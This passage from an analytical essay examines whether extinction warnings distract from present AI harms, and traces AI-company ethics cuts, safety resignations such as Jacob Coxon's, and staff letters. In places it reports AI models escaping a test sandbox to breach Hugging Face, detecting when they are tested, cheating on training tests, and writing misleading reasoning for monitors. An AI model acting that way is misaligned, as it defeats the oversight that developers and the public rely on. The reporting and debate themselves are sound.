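Others extended the argument to money, law and the companies' interests. Joy Buolamwini, whose audits of face-recognition systems had embarrassed several companies, said that October that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's account of AI benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. According to the article, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. In June 2023 a Nature editorial said that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment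 and weakening the case for regulating them.

Critics were understandably suspicious of warnings about extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted by Goudarzi (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit their companies to do anything that year. By contrast, if a chief executive admitted that his chatbot gave women worse medical advice, customers would expect him to fix it.

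The argument that warnings about extinction distract from bias can suit companies too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative. Meta was building the kind of large model that a law on catastrophic risk would cover.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Its second is that these effects distract from the harm AI is doing today.

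Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was real, whether talk of extinction had caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They found the argument largely unsupported. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They accepted that some distraction was possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the dispute over its letter, but anyone can check the reasoning.

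The critics also have to show that warnings about extinction draw attention that would otherwise go to bias. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on biased hiring tools or on an unrelated issue such as farm subsidies.

### Shared remedies, attention and the size of the harm

One reply is that both concerns call for many of the same remedies. The AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing today's problems could also help prevent extinction. Gebru and colleagues' own demands fit this view. They wanted the law to make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do, which would help people check a model for racial bias or for knowledge of dangerous viruses.

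Some measures address only one of the two concerns. Laws about catastrophe tend to cover only the largest models, but a hiring tool a tiny fraction of that size can discriminate. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased and toxic text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about a machine that escapes human control.

A second reply is that attention can grow, because people who become frightened of one danger from a technology may start asking about its other dangers. Research output is at least consistent with this. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Ethics research evidently continued while extinction became a popular subject,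 though nobody knows how much more of it there would otherwise have been.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the two groups seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. People who rarely write papers together may also be slow to support each other's warnings, even when they want the same rule.

These figures may overstate how separate the camps are, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also found the split too simple, since much safety research is ordinary engineering to make systems robust and reliable.

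The third reply is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price calls this principle "big bang, low bar". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) illustrates it with an internal warning. Six months before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his managers that its rubber seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a failure risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price argues that with eight billion lives at stake, people who want to set aside the danger of extinction carry a very heavy burden of proof.

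*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a rejoinder to the May 2023 statement, argues that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry's leaders should have shut down their data centres. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because software escaping its limits is no longer hypothetical. In summer 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into another company during testing, though this falls far short of extinction.

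Price's principle establishes that companies should take a small chance of catastrophe seriously, but not how they should divide a budget between a danger that may never arrive and a tool that is rejecting qualified women now. Price acknowledges that resources are finite and recommends that the same community work on both problems.

### What people think after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*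 to keep the tone the same across groups.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing the dangers. In the second, they rated how likely the dangers were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all of these questions.

Reading headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

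In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. Critics would predict this drop, since a biased loan decision looks small next to the end of humanity. But the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it, finding a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

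The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers indifferent to bias. They are weaker evidence about a news editor choosing a lead story, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly. Participants also did not spend months reading about extinction instead of bias, which is closer to what the critics fear. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

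### Grants and legislative time

The evidence on funding is limited. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It also increased its support for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. So the best-known critics did not suddenly lose their funding, but foundations plan grants months ahead, and these may have been decided before the statement. Grants to two recipients are also too little evidence to tell whether funding for safety research grew much faster.

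Governments divided their attention differently. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said existing international and national bodies could best handle present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later sided with the critics, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

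Swoboda and colleagues cite California as evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract from other AI harms, because Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. This shows a legislature can handle both subjects. However, legislators spent months on SB 1047 before the veto, and counting signed bills doesn't account for that time.

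### Ethics teams since 2022

AI companies did cut their bias and ethics teams, but the cuts began before warnings about extinction became front-page news. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer reported that the company reduced it to about seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest in early 2023, while keeping its separate Office of Responsible AI. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The pause letter came out after these layoffs.

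Elon Musk dismissed most of Twitter's ethics team in November 2022, within days of buying the company, as part of a mass layoff. Four months later he signed the pause letter. His signature can't have caused the earlier dismissals, but the critics can fairly question his sincerity, since he had removed people whose job was to address the risks of AI before he warned the public about them.

Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in late 2023, when talk of extinction was common. A Chinese commentary on Silicon Valley's ethicists, *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), attributes the decision to Meta's wish to develop large models faster. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have been the reason, since Meta's head of global affairs was publicly playing down that risk.

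Pressure to release products explains cuts to both safety and bias teams better than competition between them does. Safety teams should have prospered if concern about extinction had been drawing resources away from bias work. Some did, but OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superhuman AI in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

Federal policy on bias changed for a different reason, which was that the Trump administration objected to the politics of bias work. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. Trump also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard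 of ideological neutrality. The administration was cool towards safety too, and dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, but the Action Plan kept tests for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons. Federal attention to some catastrophic risks therefore outlasted attention to bias, although nothing suggests that one displaced the other.

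Chloé Bakalar's career spans most of these changes. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that she was Meta's chief ethicist from November 2021 to August 2025. She therefore stayed for more than a year after Meta broke up its responsible-AI team. She then joined OpenAI and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. The Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* quotes a person familiar with her role who said she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement.

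OpenAI's spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar had similarly told a recent conference that no one person should serve as an AI developer's moral centre. But she was leading the work when she said it, and many of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had complained about the lack of a clear owner.

Bakalar declined to comment, so any explanation for her departure is a guess, including 波波夫's view that commercial pressure drove her out. Nobody has publicly connected it with attention to extinction. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at around the same time. The Financial Times reports that AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers, though the subjects they work on seem to be shifting. Bakalar worked mainly on ethical approaches to building models, how people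 interact with them and whether machines could be conscious. An OpenAI employee who finds that a model marks down women's CVs can still report it to Compliance, but has no dedicated ethicist to help argue that it matters.

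## Speaking in public: resignations and joint letters

Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI without a public announcement, but other researchers have warned the public when they left, or have stayed and signed letters with hundreds of colleagues. Both methods bypass the managers and committees who can stall a concern inside a company.

### What leaving adds to a warning and what it removes

Economists call a message a costly signal when sending it requires a sacrifice that people would rarely make unless they believed the message. Suppose two engineers think their company is cutting corners on safety. One mentions it over lunch, while the other writes it in a resignation letter, giving up $2 million in shares she would have received two months later. Her listeners can rule out idle complaint, because few people would give up that much money just to complain. They still can't tell whether she is right,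 since sincere people often misjudge risks.

How much people give up by resigning varies a lot. A well-known researcher can often move to a rival company at similar pay. Someone who quits the industry, or leaves before her shares vest (become hers to keep), gives up far more.

Leaving also frees people to speak, which was Hinton's stated reason for quitting Google. A former employee doesn't need anyone's approval to give an interview, though she must still keep the company's secrets and may have signed a contract that forbids criticism.

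An employee who resigns to speak publicly loses access to new test results, so what she knows gets older every month. The company also loses a dissenting vote. Suppose five people advise on whether to release a model, and two of them usually want more testing. If one of those two resigns in protest and someone keener on launching takes the seat, there will be a four-to-one majority for release when the next model comes up.

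How much influence a person gives up by resigning depends on whether people at the company were listening to them. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon by sending DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Turner said that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing what he had sent (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He left in June 2026. By his account, he had little influence to lose, at least over that decision.

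### Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike gave his reasons on Twitter a few days later, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

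Leike's point about computing power was the most useful part of his criticism, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Anyone with the company's records could have compared that promise with what the team received. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so he continued his research and probably gave up less than someone who left the industry.

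Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted the letter he had sent to his colleagues. In it he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He may have withheld his reasons on purpose, since the head of a safeguards team knows things he shouldn't publish. But readers could not tell what he wanted Anthropic to do differently, and some laughed at him. PC Gamer called the letter an "epic vaguepost" and quoted a commentator who said that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre".

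Two days after Sharma resigned, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in an essay for the *New York Times*. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Readers needed no technical knowledge to follow this complaint. A man who tells a chatbot about his failing marriage is providing the sort of information that advertisers pay for. OpenAI could have met her objection by changing a business plan, but it is hard to say what would have satisfied Sharma.

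Entrepreneur described these exits as part of a wave that included two xAI co-founders who quit that week, but it quoted no safety complaint from either. Researchers leave AI companies for many reasons, so a count of departures will overstate the number of warnings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Before the next prominent resignation, the public had seen an AI system escape its makers' control in a small way. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models inside a sealed-off computer system. Without being asked to, the models got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said that OpenAI took days to find out.

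Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can redesign itself.

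Coxon criticised his two employers for different reasons. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but believed that no other company would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He urged researchers at AI companies to consider calling for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

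Coxon's claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 attracted the most attention. He said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or a safety rule. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually lead the company to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also described models' ability to detect when researchers are testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work.

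Many newspapers and politicians called Coxon a whistleblower. He fits Near and Miceli's definition if he thought the race was illegitimate and not merely unwise, and he seems to have thought so. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous technology blog, quotes Coxon as writing that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (office chat software).

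### Colleagues who agreed in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He said Coxon was correct, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His reply alone had about 40 million views two days later.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account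 "broadly accurate".

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected similar posts from other insiders. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Zeteo asked why they had all taken so long to speak out.

These replies are good evidence of what some senior people at the companies believe. They can't show how common the belief is, because an engineer who thought the danger was small had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of millions of people. Nolan cites a better measure, a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine-learning researcher in it gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans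 losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate was therefore high but not eccentric.

Anthropic's official response was much more guarded. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

### Why Coxon reached so many people

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. A view is one appearance on a screen, so each post reached fewer people than its view count, but the difference is still very large. Coxon was the least senior of the three and had not worked in safety.

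The blogger paddo credits the resigner's colleagues for the attention the resignation received, arguing that a resignation is one person's claim until the company's own head of alignment endorses it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also attributes politicians' reaction to the colleagues' support. This is plausible, since earlier resigners got little open support from staff who remained. But colleagues' support can't be the whole explanation, because Hubinger was replying to a post that was already spreading.

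Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. When Leike left, few Americans had an opinion about the data centres that run AI. A majority came to oppose them during February and March 2026, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon was speaking to people who already disliked the industry. The Hugging Face breach must have helped too, because he could point to an actual incident.

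Part of the reach was probably luck. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A small early advantage, such as the right account sharing a post in its first ten minutes, can decide which of two identical warnings spreads. Because this can happen as easily to a false claim as to a true one, Coxon's 169 million views are no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

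He also had help from the *Wall Street Journal*, which quoted him in an exclusive 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and from three AI policy accounts, which shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics took this as a sign of an organised campaign. As paddo replies, anyone who wants an announcement noticed briefs a journalist beforehand, and the companies do the same for their own announcements.

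### The response in Congress

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction among US lawmakers as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, another Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

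Some of this was under way before Coxon resigned. Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", although The News International credits Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together. According to paddo, Sanders was already drafting his own bill too.

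The people who control what Congress votes on showed little urgency. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House had only four working days left before the November elections and that its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

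The companies' leaders reacted faster, at least in words. Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down (WGAU, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). In late September President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", signed an agreement under which the companies would take voluntary steps and largely police themselves.

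### Testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. All 51 members took part as a single committee for the first time since 2022, and the session lasted ten hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she might subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed to come. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, received a subpoena but did not attend.

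Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. He blamed a start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which might suit a photo-sharing app but not this technology.

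Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely, under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the companies were poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse at it, and that their safety fixes might prove to be "duct tape that will fall off later". He had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he had to rely on other people's accounts of recent events such as the Hugging Face breach.

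Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of the worst case, but none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know whether it was 1%, 10% or 20% and didn't think it mattered. She had a point, since any of those numbers would justify strict precautions. But a company needs to be able to tell a 1% risk from a 20% risk to know whether its precautions have reduced the danger.

Outsiders had written for decades about intelligent machines escaping human control, and insiders mainly added that the people building the machines took the possibility seriously. Menin therefore gave whistleblowers too much credit in saying that they "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

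### David Robinson

Five days after the hearing, National Public Radio broadcast an interview with David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI who had quit over safety concerns. Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that Robinson said the "culture is broken" at the company. At the time, OpenAI was in a public dispute with three workers it had fired.

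A charge about culture is hard for outsiders to check because parts of culture, such as how a manager reacts when someone asks for another week of tests, leave no record. But the charge is also hard for a company to refute, and a safety lead would have sat in many of the relevant meetings. Robinson was better placed than Coxon to judge how OpenAI handled safety, yet he reached far fewer people.

### How a joint letter spreads the risk

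A person who signs a letter with hundreds of colleagues keeps her job, access and vote, and each additional name makes her safer. If a company were willing to fire five signers, chosen at random, each signer's chance of dismissal would be 50% with ten signers and 0.5% with a thousand. Firing many more would hurt the company, because it would have to replace scarce specialists.

A company that retaliates is more likely to target the people who wrote and circulated the letter than the 800th signer. Organisers can reduce the risk for early signers by collecting names in confidence and publishing only when they have enough. They can also allow anonymous signatures, which some signers of the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter chose.

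Joint letters can also reveal opinions that people have been hiding. An engineer who thinks she is the only worried person on her floor will usually say nothing. If 40 colleagues sign a letter, she learns she was mistaken and signs too, which may persuade the next person. The same process can push people to sign letters they doubt, because a missing name stands out once almost everyone else has signed.

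Joint letters are safer for the people who sign them, but less detailed. A text that a thousand people will sign can't include one person's test results, and any clause that might put somebody off tends to get cut.

### Google staff against Project Maven

In the best-known joint action at an AI company, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to cancel Project Maven, its drone contract with the Pentagon, and to promise never to build technology for war. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

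In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The staff's influence is unusually clear here, because Google had defended the work until they objected, and it made the decision within about two months of their objection.

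The employees changed what Google did, but other contractors continued Maven for the Pentagon. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The Pentagon deal that Turner failed to stop came later. A company can withdraw a promise to its staff at any time, and by 2025 many of the people who had won the pledge, including Meredith Whittaker, had left.

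### The OpenAI staff letter of 2023

Employees can also use a joint letter against the people who are supposed to restrain their company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

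The signers had several motives. Many thought, correctly, that the board had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. They also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that some staff had feared that the company would collapse and that they would face retaliation if Altman returned.

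A law firm's review for the new board concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. Still, people often describe this episode as a defeat for safety. The board was the only body that could overrule the chief executive, and its new members had seen the old board fail when it tried. Whittaker is right that employees can jointly refuse to work, but they can use that power to speed a company up as well as to slow it down.

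### The letter of July 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,300 employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic.

Employees who signed this letter took little risk, because they were publicly agreeing with the founders of their own company. A signature was therefore a weak signal of any one person's conviction, although the seniority of the signers gave the letter more authority. The July signers also addressed a government that could easily ignore them, whereas the signers of the Google and OpenAI letters asked their own employers for something specific, and those at OpenAI threatened to quit if they did not get it.

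Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated the incidents, partly in response to growing concern. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter is also a reason to doubt that Coxon revealed a secret, since hundreds of insiders had already said publicly by September that AI was moving too fast. They used the language of policy, while Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all".

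### Anonymous accounts in November 2026

Other insiders spoke to a journalist anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside and around the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

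The sources gave more technical detail than Coxon had. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests. Researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced internal models were showing less of it or writing misleading versions for the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

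OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. As Mills reports them, neither reply contradicted the central claim.

Anonymity let people who still had access describe current models, which neither Coxon nor Kokotajlo could do by then. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source ran the tests or heard about them secondhand. They have to trust that the journalist checked, and two dozen sources are reassuring only if they were not all repeating the same few conversations.

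### The cases compared

| Case | Seniority | Specific evidence | Corroboration by colleagues | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Staff of many ranks | A named contract | Over 4,000 signers | Before the contract's renewal | Google let it lapse and made a pledge, dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Almost the whole company | None about safety | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Days after Altman's dismissal | Altman returned; most of the directors left |
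| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of a research team | Shortage of computing power | Partial agreement from Altman | Six months after Altman's return | 6.1 million views; OpenAI dissolved his team |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of a safety team | None named | Little from serving staff | As opinion turned against data centres | About 1 million views; some mockery |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher | Advertising plans | Little from serving staff | As OpenAI moved into advertising | National press coverage |
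| July 2026 letter | From staff to founders | The recent breach | Over 1,300 signers | Soon after the breach | Wide notice; some training paused |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher, not in safety | What colleagues said in private | Hubinger, Marks and others | After the breach, before Anthropic's share sale | 169 million views; executives endorsed a slowdown |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Safety lead | A general charge about culture | Complaints from three fired workers | Days after the New York hearing | National radio interview |
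| Anonymous accounts, November 2026 | Unknown | Behaviour of unreleased models | Over two dozen sources | After Anthropic's share sale | Public replies from both companies |

Recognition was not closely related to seniority or evidence. Leike had both but reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. The companies conceded most clearly in 2018 and 2023, when large numbers of employees made one demand that a chief executive or board could grant immediately. These nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and they are the ones that became famous.

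### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspected that Coxon's warning was an advertisement. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and saying that a product might conquer the world can make it sound like a good investment. In a blog post on *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Sebastian Benthall observed that the subject had returned to the news just as AI companies had share sales coming up. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each warning by putting in billions more.

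Coxon's finances count against the suspicion. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if frightening talk raised the value of the whole industry. But he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and it seems unlikely that he said either to raise the value of his shares.

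The colleagues who agreed with him are harder to judge, because they kept their jobs and presumably their shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well have meant it, but he gave up nothing by saying it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is more persuasive, because someone trying to promote the company would probably have left it out.

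Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made nearly the opposite complaint. In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*). If Marcus is right, the warnings attract investors, while Moreno evidently thought they should deter them. The reported valuation doesn't strongly support either view. It was approaching $2 trillion the day after Coxon's thread and was still close to that when Moreno wrote. These figures are rough, and the many other events affecting AI companies at the time could have masked a modest effect in either direction.

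Azeem Azhar, an investor and writer on AI, wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE that if Anthropic honestly believed in the danger, the danger would have to appear in its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company's risks. By early October, according to a headline in The Straits Times, Anthropic's filing did warn that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker proof of that belief than Azhar suggested, because lawyers put almost every imaginable danger in a prospectus, since investors can sue over the ones a company leaves out.

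The marketing objection applies better to executives than to people who resign. Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of slowing down, which said that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He may be sincere, and he has a respectable argument that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. But as paddo points out, he accepted Coxon's diagnosis while rejecting the remedy, so he could gain a reputation for honesty without giving up anything Coxon had asked for.

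Warnings may be true even if they raise share prices. A drug company's shares can rise when a scientist reports that its new painkiller is extremely strong, and the scientist may be right that it is also dangerous.

### Are they alarmist?

Some of Coxon's critics attacked his experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reprints the reply. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, by his own account, and at OpenAI for more than two years before that. Marcus, who disagrees with him about extinction, defended him on this point and said the false figure might come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

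Marcus makes a more useful distinction between what Coxon could know and what he couldn't. After three years at two companies, Coxon could testify to what his colleagues thought. But whether AI could kill everyone depends on questions about war, industry and human resilience, and training language models doesn't make someone an expert on those. Marcus says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting to take over to killing every last person.

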